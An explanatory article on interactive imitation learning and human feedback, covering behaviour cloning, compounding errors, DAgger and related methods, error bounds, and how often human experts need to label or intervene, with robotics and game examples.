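# Interactive learning from human feedback on a learner's own behaviour, and how often people need to oversee it

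## What does it mean to learn from feedback on the learner's own behaviour?

Interactive learning from human feedback covers machine-learning methods in which people correct or judge what a system does during training, and the next round of training uses their responses. Roboticists teach machines to drive, fold towels and pack boxes this way, and AI companies use a version of it to train chatbots. In robotics it is usually called interactive imitation learning, which *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari et al., 2022) defines as learning from a teacher who stays involved while the learner makes a sequence of decisions. The methods differ in what the person supplies and how often, and "how often" can mean three separate things.

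### A learner that steers a car

Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. It took in a camera image shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels and output a steering direction, from sharp left to sharp right. To train it, a person drove the van along a road for about five minutes while a program repeatedly paired the latest image with the person's current steering direction.

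This van can illustrate most of the field's vocabulary. The state is the situation in which the learner has to decide, here the van's position on the road and what lies ahead. The network receives only an observation of the state, the camera image, which can leave out a good deal. The action is what the learner does, here a steering direction. The policy, usually written π, is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state. In ALVINN, the policy is the network with its current weights. One run of the policy is an episode, and it produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The expert is whoever knows how to do the task, usually a person, though a slow but accurate planning program can also serve as the expert.

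The same terms apply to a language model. The policy is the model, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a little more text. A trajectory is a finished response or, for a model that works as an agent, a whole session.

Behaviour cloning means fitting a policy to recorded expert actions, without further input from the expert. It is ordinary supervised learning, with the expert's action as the right answer for each state. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) described it as the dominant way to train systems that map sensor readings directly to driving commands.

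An expert who keeps the van in the middle of the road never produces an example of steering back from the edge, as Pomerleau pointed out. When the network drives alone, it sooner or later drifts a little, and the camera shows a view that the training data don't cover. If the network then steers badly, the van moves further from the middle, where the views are less familiar and the network steers even worse. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how small errors compound in this way until the learner has left the expert's path.

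The underlying problem is distribution shift, which many papers call "covariate shift", where the situations in the training data differ from those the learner reaches by its own actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) describes the problem in terms of the states each policy reaches. Let d(π) be the distribution of states that a policy π reaches when it runs, and let π* be the expert's policy. Behaviour cloning minimises the average error over d(π*), but how well the learner drives depends on its error over d(π), which changes every time the policy does. More hours of the same careful driving don't help much, because they mostly add views from the middle of the road.

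Pomerleau got around this with software that shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, in which the van seemed to sit off-centre or at an angle. The software also worked out how the driver's steering should change to match. This works when the geometry of the camera and the ground is known and a simple steering model is enough. The equivalent for handling a crumpled towel or holding a conversation is much less clear. The more general remedy is to let the learner act and have a person respond to where it ends up.

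### The feedback loop

The loop has four steps:

1. Act: run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Collect feedback: have a person correct or judge some of that behaviour.
3. Add the feedback to the dataset.
4. Retrain on the enlarged dataset, and go back to step 1 with the new policy.

Ideally, the expert would label the states that the finished policy will reach, but nobody knows which states those are until the policy exists. Celemin and colleagues call this a chicken-or-egg problem. Repeating the loop addresses it because each version of the policy gives a better guess at the states the next one will reach. Training usually starts with some behaviour cloning, since an untrained car would collect corrections for situations that never recur once it can drive.

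"Retrain" here means changing the policy itself. A robot that sees a cup move and adjusts its reach is reacting to a new observation with the same policy. For this reason, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, distinguish retraining from reacting to a new observation.

Data are on-policy when they come from the version of the policy now being trained. After a few rounds, most of the dataset comes from earlier versions, so it is no longer on-policy, but many methods still train on it.

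Three families of methods carry out the four steps differently. In the first, expert action labels, the expert says which action would have been right in the states the learner visited. The standard example is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), by Ross and colleagues. It retrains the policy on all the labels gathered so far.

In an intervention, a person takes control for a stretch of steps and then hands it back. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the expert let the learner drive until the car got into a state that looked unsafe, took over by turning the steering wheel, brought the car back to safety and pressed a button to return control. Only the steps under the expert's control went into the dataset as labels. Other designs keep more steps. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also trains on the robot's own actions if the operator has confirmed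 the episode as a success, and it tags each stretch of actions by whether the human or the policy produced it.

With preference comparisons, the person never supplies an action. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They used the answers to train a reward model, which predicts how good a piece of behaviour is. The policy then learned by trial and error to score well on those predictions.

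| Family | Act | Collect feedback | Add to the dataset | Retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert action labels (Ross and colleagues) | The policy runs, sometimes sharing control with the expert | The expert gives the right action for each visited state | States with the expert's actions | The policy |
| Interventions (Kelly and colleagues) | The policy runs until the expert takes over | The expert steers back to safety | States and actions from the takeover | The policy |
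| Preference comparisons (Christiano and colleagues) | The policy produces many trajectories | A person picks the better of two clips | Both clips and the choice | The reward model, and the policy against it |

The last row has two models to retrain, and they don't have to be updated at the same rate. Christiano and colleagues ran acting, comparing and reward-model fitting as separate parallel processes, so the policy could train extensively between one human answer and the next.

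### Fixed datasets and programmed rewards

When a learner trains on a fixed dataset, all the data exist before training starts. Behaviour cloning works this way, and so does offline reinforcement learning, which learns from logs of past actions and their outcomes. Researchers are still developing this approach. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), for example, avoids new labels and extra recovery demonstrations to test how well a driving policy can perform using only existing data. This approach is useful because nobody has to ride in a car driven by a half-trained policy or be on call.

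The feedback loop is distinctive because the learner's behaviour determines which data come next; human involvement alone is not enough. A file of preferences about an older model's responses is human feedback on a learner's behaviour, but a developer who trains on it once and stops has completed only one pass through the loop.

In reinforcement learning with a programmed reward, the learner also trains on the results of its own actions, but the judgement comes from code, which might give the car points for every metre it stays in its lane. Code can easily compute such points millions of times, while Christiano and colleagues considered direct human scoring prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. But some things that people recognise at a glance, such as a properly scrambled egg (their example), are hard to write a program to recognise.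 A reward model is a compromise, a program trained on a limited number of human judgements that can then score everything else.

Many systems combine these approaches. In *ALOE* (2026), a person takes over from a robot arm or shows it how to recover, and the training algorithm also learns from which attempts succeeded or failed.

### Three meanings of "how often"

Celemin and colleagues replace the reward of standard reinforcement learning with a feedback signal in two parts. One part, h, is the content of the feedback. The other, g, is 1 at steps where the person gave feedback and 0 everywhere else. Averaging g over a run gives the query rate, the share of the learner's steps, episodes or responses on which a person gives feedback. Basic DAgger has a query rate of 100% because the expert labels every state the learner visits. Gu and colleagues report an "intervention ratio", the fraction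 of executed steps under human control, which is a query rate by steps. The query rate can vary greatly with the unit. If a driver takes over once in each of ten runs, for 50 steps out of 1,000, the query rate is 5% by steps and 100% by episodes.

The retraining interval is the amount of new feedback, or the time, between policy updates. Kelly and colleagues started with 10,000 expert labels and then retrained after roughly every 2,000 more. *ALOE* waits for a set number of successful runs, such as 50 for a task with a phone. In the system of Gu and colleagues, training runs continuously in the background and produces a new version after every five accepted episodes, but the robot switches to it only between episodes. The interval that matters for the loop is the one between switches, because the learner's behaviour doesn't change until the robot switches.

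Feedback delay is the time between an action and the human judgement of it. Even a person watching live can't always judge an action immediately, because many current robot policies commit to a short sequence of actions at once. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) notes that a bad motion may be partly complete before the operator can see what it will lead to. With recorded clips, the delay lasts until someone reviews them. A correction given within a second may still sit in the dataset until the next retraining, so Gao and colleagues track the age of experience separately from feedback delay.

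An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. A car makes ten steering decisions a second, and an expert has time to give exactly 1,000 action labels.

| Plan | Driving | Query rate (by steps) | Retraining interval | Feedback delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One batch | 10,000 steps in one go | 10% | 1,000 labels | About a day |
| Ten days | 1,000 steps a day | 10% | 100 labels | About a day |
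| Live | Ten sessions of 100 steps | 100% | 100 labels | Under a second |

In the one-batch plan, the car drives for about 17 minutes, and the next day the expert labels every tenth image from the recording. All 1,000 labels are for situations that the original policy led to. If the retrained car starts cutting corners in a new way, there are no labels left to correct it with.

The ten-day plan changes only the retraining interval. Each day's 100 labels cover the newest policy's driving, so the last batch addresses mistakes the car makes after nine rounds of correction. But the expert has to come back ten times, and someone has to run the training ten times.

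In the live plan, the expert rides along and turns a second steering wheel, which records the expert's steering but does not control the car. Every step gets a label almost at once. But the driving now totals 100 seconds, and images a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so many of the labels are redundant. The second wheel is also a problem because people steer by feeling the car respond. Kelly and colleagues object that an expert whose actions have no effect on the car gets no such response.

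All three plans could be described as "1,000 expert labels", and it is hard to tell from the table alone which of them gives the best driver.

### What counts as labour

The number of labels is a poor guide to the work behind them as well. Human labour in the loop comes in four kinds:

- Labelling is answering questions about behaviour, such as what the right action was or which clip is better. For Christiano and colleagues, an average comparison took a contractor three to five seconds.
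- Operating is controlling the machine, in takeovers and in demonstrations. Resetting the scene after a failure belongs here too; in *ALOE* the same person does both.
- Watching is following what the learner does, ready to step in.
- Switching attention is dropping other work, taking control, finding out what is going on, and later handing control back.

*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) defines the burden on the supervisor as B = L × C + D, where C is the expected number of switches between human and robot control in an episode, L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions, and D is the expected number of steps the human controls. Suppose a person gives 20 corrective actions. In ten takeovers of two actions each, control switches 20 times and the burden is 20L + 20. In two takeovers of ten actions each, control switches four times and the burden is 4L + 20. If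 a switch takes as long as 30 actions, the burdens are 620 and 140, even though the number of corrections and the query rate by steps are the same.

The formula does not count time spent watching. Hoque and colleagues had in mind a machine-gated system, in which the robot decides when to ask for help and can pause until someone arrives, so the supervisor is free to do other things in the meantime. In a human-gated system, the person decides when to step in and so has to keep watching. If they watch for an hour and take control for one minute, the query rate is less than 2%, but they have still worked for an hour. The watcher's silence also doesn't always mean approval. In the formal set-up of *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025), a teacher who notices a poor action can correct it but doesn't have to.

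Real-world tests can need more than one person overseeing the learner. When Kelly and colleagues trained their policy on a physical car, one person gave corrections through an auxiliary steering wheel and pedals, while a separate safety driver monitored the car throughout but provided no labels.

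## Why train on the learner's own mistakes?

Having an expert label a half-trained car's driving takes more effort than recording the expert driving. The extra effort makes sense only if recordings of good driving leave a problem that more recordings can't fix.

Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes a cloned policy that steers a car in a racing game and soon drives off the road. The cause was compounding error, the same drift into unfamiliar views that happens with a cloned van. A program that sorts photos doesn't have this problem, because getting one photo wrong doesn't change the next. The driving model wasn't too simple, since a linear model was adequate for the task. It also hadn't just memorised its training examples, since its error was about the same on recordings kept out of training. It failed even with a very large training set.

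### How fast errors add up

Ross and colleagues consider a task of T steps with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. J(π) is the total cost that a policy π can expect over a run. Let ε be the probability that a cloned policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the policy would make about Tε mistakes per run. Because mistakes do have an effect, the guarantee for behaviour cloning is much weaker:

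J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in states like those in the training data. Its chance of making any mistake during the run is at most Tε. After a mistake, it may reach states the training data doesn't cover, and in the worst case it incurs a loss of 1 at every remaining step. Multiplying a chance of at most Tε by a loss of up to T gives an expected loss of at most T²ε.

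Suppose T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001. The learner then makes a mistake in roughly one run in ten. If such a run can lose up to 1,000, the average extra loss can be as high as 100 per run. If mistakes did not compound, the average would be 0.1.

A game adapted from Vodrahalli (2017), in *Imitation Learning*, comes close to this worst case. In each round, one of two buttons is right, and a picture shows whether it is the same button as in the previous round. The player remembers only which button it pressed last. An expert who never errs can repeat or switch as the picture shows. A learner that copies this rule and slips once will then press the wrong button in every round until it slips again. Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009), in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, give a formula for the expected number of errors in problems of this kind, which they credit to Matti Kääriäinen. If the chance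 of a slip in each round is 0.0001, the formula gives about 47 errors in 1,000 rounds.

This way of counting suits button presses and words, which either match the expert's or don't. A steering angle almost never matches the expert's exactly, and with continuous actions like this the problem can be worse. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error in a run can be exponentially larger, as T grows, than the error on the expert's states. This can happen even in a stable system, where small disturbances die away by themselves. In their simulation of a deliberately hard system, doing nothing eventually beat every learned policy they tried.

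The result for stable systems applies to smooth, deterministic policies that learn only from expert data. Committing to several actions at once can avoid the compounding errors, as can training on expert data that cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that errors compound less severely when actions are discrete. Later theory further narrows the gap between cloning and interactive training.

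### A better bound, on different states

Now suppose that a policy π disagrees with the expert with probability ε on the states that π itself reaches. Ross and colleagues prove that

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

where u is the recoverability of the task, the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

The proof compares a series of runs in which the learner drives first and the expert finishes, with the switch coming one step later each time. For a task of four steps, the series looks like this:

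| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Expert | Expert | Expert | Expert |
| B | Learner | Expert | Expert | Expert |
| C | Learner | Learner | Expert | Expert |
| D | Learner | Learner | Learner | Expert |
| E | Learner | Learner | Learner | Learner |

In runs C and D, the learner acts for the first two steps, so both runs reach step 3 with the learner's own distribution of states. At step 3, the expert acts in run C and the learner acts in run D. From step 4 on, the expert acts in both. The expected costs can therefore differ only if the learner and the expert disagree at step 3, and a disagreement there adds at most u. So switching from C to D raises the expected cost by at most u times the probability of a disagreement at step 3.

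The same reasoning works for every other pair of neighbouring runs. It takes T moves to get from A, whose cost is J(π*), to E, whose cost is J(π). Since ε is the average probability of disagreement over the T steps, the T probabilities add up to Tε, and the total extra cost is at most uTε.

| | Behaviour cloning | Low error on the learner's own states |
|---|---|---|
| States over which ε is an average | The expert's, d(π*) | The learner's, d(π) |
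| Most extra cost | T²ε | uTε |
| With T = 1,000, ε = 0.0001, u = 5 | 100 | 0.5 |

The two ε in the last row are different measurements. A developer can estimate the first by keeping some expert recordings out of training and testing the policy on them. To estimate the second, someone has to run the policy and ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches. A policy that errs once in 10,000 steps on the expert's road might err on every third step near the edge, so using its error rate on the recordings in uTε would give a meaningless number.

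Low error is also harder to achieve on the learner's own states, but the error doesn't need to be as low. With u = 5, the learner could disagree with the expert 200 times as often, on 2% of its own steps, before uTε reached 100.

The size of u depends on the task. If the expert can bring the car back to the middle of the road within a few steps, u stays small however long the drive is. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, even the expert cannot recover, so u can be as large as T and the second bound is no better than the first.

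### From forward training to DAgger

The second bound is useful only if we can train a policy that does well on its own states. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proposed two methods that gradually pass control from the expert to the learner. In forward training, one policy learns only the first step. It then takes that step, the expert takes over, and a second policy learns the second step from what the expert does. Each policy therefore trains on the same distribution of states it will face in testing, but a task of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 policies, trained in order, and the learner can't do the whole task until the last one is ready. Their other method, SMILe, starts with the expert in full control and in each round transfers some of the probability of acting to a newly trained policy. The result is a random mixture of policies, so weak early ones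 still sometimes act. SMILe resembles the earlier SEARN, which Daumé and colleagues designed for problems such as labelling every word in a sentence. SEARN also mixes old and new policies, but it trains on an estimated cost for every possible action, whereas SMILe uses only the expert's choice. In the worst-case analysis, SEARN needs 2T³ ln T rounds for a task of T steps, or about 14 billion when T is 1,000. Daumé and colleagues consider that pessimistic and decide when to stop by testing on separate data.

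DAgger produces a single deterministic policy. In the version below, π̂ᵢ is the learner's policy in round i, and πᵢ is the mixture of learner and expert that chooses the actions in that round.

1. Start with an empty dataset D.
2. Choose any initial policy π̂₁.
3. Repeat lines 4 to 8 for rounds i = 1 to N.
4. Set πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ. At each step, the expert acts with probability βᵢ, and otherwise the learner acts.
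5. Run πᵢ for one or more trajectories of T steps.
6. Pair every state in those trajectories with the action the expert would take there.
7. Add these pairs to D.
8. Train the next policy, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on all of D.
9. After the last round, return whichever π̂ᵢ does best in a validation test.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* explains that the plus sign in line 4 means switching at random between the expert and the learner, not averaging their actions. If the expert would pass a tree on the left and the learner would pass it on the right, averaging their steering would lead straight into the tree.

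β is the share of control left to the expert during collection. It is easy to confuse with the query rate, which stays at 100% by steps whatever β is. Lowering β saves no labelling and only changes which states get labels. The retraining interval is one round. The algorithm doesn't fix the feedback delay, since the labels only have to arrive before the next training in line 8.

Ross and colleagues usually set β₁ = 1, which makes the first round ordinary behaviour cloning. In the simplest version, β is 0 from the second round on. Alternatively, β can shrink by a constant factor each round, so the expert keeps some control while the learner is still poor.

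### Why retrain on all the old data?

Suppose each new policy trains only on the corrections from the latest round. If the learner drifts to the left edge of the road, the next policy learns to steer right and drifts to the right edge. The policy after that trains only on corrections from the right edge, so it has no examples of what to do at the left edge. The learner could swing back and forth like this for a long time. Training on the corrections from all rounds together forces the policy to handle both edges.

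Ross and colleagues make this precise by treating training as an online learning problem, in which a learner repeatedly makes a choice before finding out how it will be scored. In round i, the choice is the policy π̂ᵢ, and the score, or loss, is how much that policy disagrees with the expert on the states visited in that round.

Regret is the learner's average loss over all rounds minus the average loss of the best single policy, chosen with hindsight. A method is "no-regret" if its regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. One such method is follow-the-leader, which in each round picks the policy that would have done best on all the rounds so far. Line 8 of DAgger does this. It works, under the right conditions, because each new round is a smaller share of the data. When added, the second round makes up half of D and the hundredth only 1%, so the policy changes less and less,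 and the one chosen before a round is close to the one that would have been best after it.

Assume for simplicity that the learner drives alone after the first round. Its loss in each round is then its error on its own states, which is the ε in uTε. Let ε_N be the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. No regret means that the learner's average loss gets close to ε_N. At least one of the learner's policies must have a loss no higher than the average, so its error on its own states is about ε_N or less. Its total cost is at most J(π*) + uTε_N, plus a constant.

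This guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The loss is bounded and strongly convex, which roughly means it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. This holds for the linear models that Ross and colleagues trained, with a penalty on large weights, but generally not for neural networks. Bagnell reports that the method often works well without it.
- Some policy of the chosen type can imitate the expert on all the collected states together. If none can, ε_N is large and the guarantee is worth little.
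- The average of β over the rounds goes to zero.
- There are enough rounds. The number has to grow roughly in proportion to uT even with unlimited driving in each round, and the proven requirement with only a few trajectories per round grows with u²T².

The guarantee also covers only the best policy in the sequence, which may not be the last. This is why line 9 includes a validation test, although Bagnell finds that the final policy is usually good enough.

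The bound also gives a first hint about how often to retrain. The error from seeing only a sample of the learner's driving depends on the total number of trajectories, however they are divided into rounds, while regret shrinks as the number of rounds grows. For a fixed amount of driving, many short rounds therefore give a better bound than a few long ones, though this ignores the time and compute that retraining takes.

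### Racing karts and Super Mario

Ross and colleagues first tried DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game similar to Mario Kart, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A linear model chose the steering five times a second from a 25-by-19-pixel image, and a human expert supplied the correct joystick positions. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap, which is about 1,000 labels, or a little over three minutes of driving. In the DAgger runs, the expert drove only in the first round.

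| Method | Falls per lap |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | About 3 to 4, with no improvement from more data |
| SMILe | About 2 after 20 rounds |
| DAgger | Almost none after 5 rounds, none after 15 |

Cloning and DAgger used the same type of model and the same number of labels, and differed in who was driving when the images were taken, so this is a fairly clean test of the basic idea. The test was also small, with a single track, and favourable, because the game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the road and recovery was always possible.

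In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The learner chose which of four buttons to press from a description of the image. Training again ran for 20 rounds, and each round added 5,000 labels, for a total of 100,000. Ross and colleagues measured how far Mario got in randomly generated stages, which averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

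Cloning stopped improving here too because the planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its demonstrations never included Mario standing right up against one. The cloned policy often walked into an obstacle and stayed there. DAgger and the other iterative methods collected labels for that situation and eventually learned to get Mario out of it. DAgger got further than SMILe, and further than SEARN at every setting tested.

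A third test, on handwriting, showed a much smaller benefit. The learner read words one letter at a time and used its guess for the previous letter to help with the next. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%. The previous guess was a small part of the learner's input compared with the image of the letter, so one mistake had little effect on later guesses.

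### How much control should the expert keep?

The Mario experiment also compared schedules for β, all of which began with the expert in full control. In one, the learner then took over completely. In the others, Ross and colleagues multiplied β by a constant factor after every round, trying factors from 0.1 to 0.9. The middle column below is calculated from the schedules.

| β after the first round | Expert's share of control over 20 rounds | Result |
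|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2,980 |
| Halves each round | 10% | 3,030 |
| Falls by a tenth each round | About 44% | Slower progress, still improving at the end |

Halving β did best, but by only 50 units, or less than 2%. With nine factors compared, a lead that small doesn't show that halving beats giving the learner full control at once. Ross and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the lead. When the early policies played alone, Mario spent a lot of time stuck in one place, and the dataset filled up with nearly identical states. An occasional move by the expert freed him, and he then reached new states.

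The slow schedule is more informative. In round 20 its β was still 0.135, so the expert made about one move in seven, or one every second and a half. Mario seldom had time to get into the kind of trouble he would get into alone. Ross and colleagues prove a limit on how much the states in a mixed run can differ from those the learner would reach alone, but the limit is uninformative until β is below 1/T, where T is the number of steps, about 150 for a Mario stage. When β halves each round, it falls below 1/150 in round 9. On the slow schedule that would take until round 49, and the experiment ended at round 20.

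So the early evidence favours giving the expert some control only at the start, if at all, and removing it quickly. Not all newer systems follow this. *VIRGO* (2026) trained a policy for a humanoid robot and varied the share of runs in which only the expert acted, using 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 100%. On both object handling and sitting down, 30% worked best and clearly beat both extremes. The comparison with 0% is imperfect, because that setting also removed the expert from the remaining runs. But expert control of some runs differs from expert control of every run, since the learner can still make mistakes in the other 70%.

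*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) trains agents built on language models with a β that starts at 1, drops to 0.8 and then 0.6, and stays there for the rest of the five rounds. The original guarantee doesn't cover a β that stays at 0.6, because it requires the average β to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

Random switching also suits some experts better than others. The Mario planner could work out the right buttons from any state, whoever had made the last move. A person at a steering wheel finds this much harder. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) points out that constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's can make the machine oscillate, which makes it difficult for the expert to give good corrections. Interventions avoid this by giving the person control for a whole stretch.

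## When does asking the expert during training cost less than plain demonstrations?

In the kart race, DAgger did far better than behaviour cloning with the same number of labels. But a label requested during training usually takes a person more effort. A driver produces ten labels a second by driving, while someone who must work out the right steering from a picture of the road may need three seconds for one. Asking the expert is worthwhile only if the requested labels are better by enough to justify the extra effort, and recent theory has questioned whether they are better at all.

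### The case for plain demonstrations

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argued that the gap between cloning and interactive training is much smaller than the T²ε and uTε bounds suggest. In newer papers, H replaces T as the number of steps in a run, and μ replaces u as recoverability. These papers also use scores instead of costs, so higher is better. Q(x, a) is the expected total score if the learner takes action a in state x and the expert handles the rest of the run. Recoverability μ is the largest value of Q(x, π*(x)) − Q(x, a) over all states, actions and steps. R is the most that a whole run can score, so μ is never larger than R. The learner's shortfall is the expert's expected score minus the learner's.

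The older argument about cloning combines two estimates. After n demonstrations, the learner's error per step, ε, is at most about log B / n, where B is the number of policies it can choose from. An error rate of ε can reduce the total score by up to RHε, which matches the T²ε bound if each step scores up to 1 and R = H. The shortfall is therefore up to about RH log B / n.

Both estimates can be exact, but not on the same task. The estimate of ε is exact when mistakes cluster in the same runs. For example, a learner that has never seen snow might drive perfectly on most days and get every step wrong on a rare snowy day. Multiplying by H then counts the same failed run H times. The factor RH is exact when mistakes are scattered, with at most one in a run. But then every demonstration gives H chances to catch the flaw, so ε is far below log B / n.

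Foster and colleagues avoid the double counting by looking at p, the probability that a run contains any mistake at all. This probability is the same whether the expert or the learner is driving, because until their first disagreement they pass through the same states. Distribution shift therefore drops out of the calculation. A policy with a given p agrees with all n demonstrations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). With B policies to choose from, it is unlikely that any policy with p well above log B / n fits them all. A run with a mistake loses at most R, so for a learner that fits every demonstration

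shortfall ≲ R log B / n

where ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The equivalent bound for DAgger, when the expert labels every step of n runs, is μH log B / n. If R = H, DAgger has the better bound only when μ is below 1. Foster and colleagues also construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies where no method can get its shortfall below a constant times H / n. This holds for interactive methods too, even though μ is only 1.

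The result for cloning has several conditions:

- The learner trains with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it by log(1/q) when it gave the expert's action a probability of q. Language models usually train this way. If the learner instead minimises the number of wrong actions and falls slightly short of a perfect fit, the factor H can come back.
- The expert's policy is one of the B policies.
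- The policy shares its parameters across steps, as when one network makes every decision. If each step has its own policy, as in forward training, log B grows with H and interactive methods regain their advantage.
- The expert always does the same thing in the same state. With an expert who acts partly at random, cloning can need a number of demonstrations proportional to H², but so can interactive methods.

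To test the effect of run length, Foster and colleagues trained learners to imitate expert networks on four tasks, rescaling the scores so that longer runs weren't worth more. In Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure walks, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert stayed about the same as runs grew from 50 to 500 steps. In the Atari game BeamRider, it got slightly smaller. It rose slightly in a simple driving game and clearly in a task where a small language model had to close brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute the rise in the bracket task to the expert's policy becoming more complex as the strings get longer.

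These experiments used a fixed number of demonstrations, so the 500-step runs supplied ten times as many labelled steps as the 50-step runs. They also didn't include an interactive method. They support the claim that long runs don't necessarily hurt cloning, but they can't show which kind of training takes less expert effort.

Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help on particular problems. In one example, which they call somewhat contrived, the expert's first move follows a very complicated rule, but a simple second move corrects any mistake in the first. Cloning has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger can get the first move wrong and learn the correction.

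### Paying by the label

In the two-state task, the learner stays in one state for the whole run, so labels for all H steps carry no more information than a label for one. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, point this out and propose counting labelled states instead of labelled trajectories. Their version of DAgger, called STAGGER, asks for one label per round:

1. Run the current policy for a whole episode.
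2. Pick one step of it at random and ask the expert what to do there.
3. Update the policy and start again.

The expert labels one step in every run, which is 0.1% of steps when runs last 1,000 steps. The learner retrains after each label. The method doesn't specify how long the expert takes to answer, but the next round can't start until the answer arrives. After N labels, the finished learner uses one of its N past versions, chosen at random at the start of each run.

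Li and Zhang prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

shortfall ≤ μH (log B + 2 log(1/δ)) / N

In the analysed version, the learner starts with equal weight on all B policies and chooses its actions according to the weights. Each label removes the policies that disagree with it. The expert's own policy is one of the B and is never removed, so the learner's total error is at most about log B, however many rounds there are. Over N rounds, the average error per step is then at most about log B / N. A run has H steps and each mistake adds at most μ to the loss, so the loss per run is at most about μH log B / N. Labelling a whole trajectory before each update would mean retraining only once every H labels, which in this kind of analysis can raise the number of labels needed by a factor of H.

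To compare this with cloning on the same budget, let C be the annotation cost ratio, the cost of one label requested during training divided by the cost of one step of an ordinary demonstration. N requested labels cost as much as CN demonstration steps, which make CN/H demonstrations. Putting that number into the bound for cloning gives

R log B ÷ (CN/H) = RH log B / (CN)

STAGGER's bound, μH log B / N, is lower when C is less than R/μ. Because the bounds leave out constant factors, Li and Zhang require C to be well below R/μ. This ratio compares the loss of a whole run with the loss from the worst single mistake that an expert could still recover from.

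The two invented cases below both use runs of 1,000 steps, with R = 1,000, log B = 10 and C = 10. The budget allows either 100 demonstrations or 10,000 requested labels. The figures leave out constants and δ.

| | Open road, μ = 5 | Cliff edge, μ = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| R/μ | 200 | 2 |
| Bound for cloning | 100 | 100 |
| Bound for STAGGER | 5 | 500 |

STAGGER's bound is 20 times lower on the open road, where C is far below R/μ, and five times higher at the cliff edge, where C is above R/μ. Many robot tasks either succeed or fail, so R is 1 and μ is the most that one wrong action can reduce the chance of success. If a single slip can break the glass the robot is carrying, μ is also 1, and requested labels would have to cost less than ordinary ones for STAGGER's bound to be lower.

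These are upper bounds, so the method with the lower bound isn't necessarily better. The bound for cloning doesn't depend on μ, and a cloned policy may do much better than 100 on a road where mistakes are easy to repair. Li and Zhang leave open how few labels an interactive method could need in general.

The calculation also leaves out the time spent running the policy. In the open-road case, 10,000 labels take 10,000 runs. At ten steps a second, that is about 278 hours of driving, compared with less than three hours for the demonstrations. Stopping each run at the chosen step would only halve the driving time. The extra driving hardly matters in a simulator, but a physical car would need a safety driver the whole time.

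C depends heavily on how the expert gives the label. If a demonstration step takes a tenth of a second and an answer about a still image takes three seconds, C is 30. Li and Zhang note that a short takeover may take the expert less time than labelling each of its states separately, which would lower C.

Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated robots that walk, hop or run, with 1,000 steps per run. On several of them, it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, so it would at least break even on those robots at a C of 2. They suggest it could still be worthwhile for Walker2D at a C of 3. The advantage was smaller on the two easier robots, Ant and Hopper. The experts were trained networks that answer instantly, so Li and Zhang chose these values of C rather than measuring them. We can't tell from these results what would happen at a C of 30.

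### Starting with some demonstrations

A developer can combine demonstrations with asking the expert during training. WARM-STAGGER, also by Li and Zhang, first discards every policy that disagrees with a set of demonstrations and then runs STAGGER on the rest. Its guarantee is roughly as good as the better of the two guarantees that demonstrations alone and STAGGER alone would give, each using only its own share of the data.

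It can also do much better than both. Li and Zhang describe an agent on a cliff edge, where any wrong action is fatal. The agent occasionally moves to a safe slope. A wrong action there takes it to a rest area, where it stays until it finds the one action that leads out. The expert never enters the rest area, so its demonstrations don't show how to leave. A cloned policy has to learn the right action almost everywhere on the slope to avoid getting stuck.

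STAGGER has the opposite problem. Its early policies fall off the cliff within a few steps, so most of the states it samples come after the fall, when no action helps. But a modest set of demonstrations can cover the whole edge, which lets the learner survive long enough to get stuck in the rest area. It spends most of the run there, so a step chosen at random for the expert to label is likely to come from that state. Li and Zhang prove that, with probability at least one half, three such labels are enough to match the expert's score.

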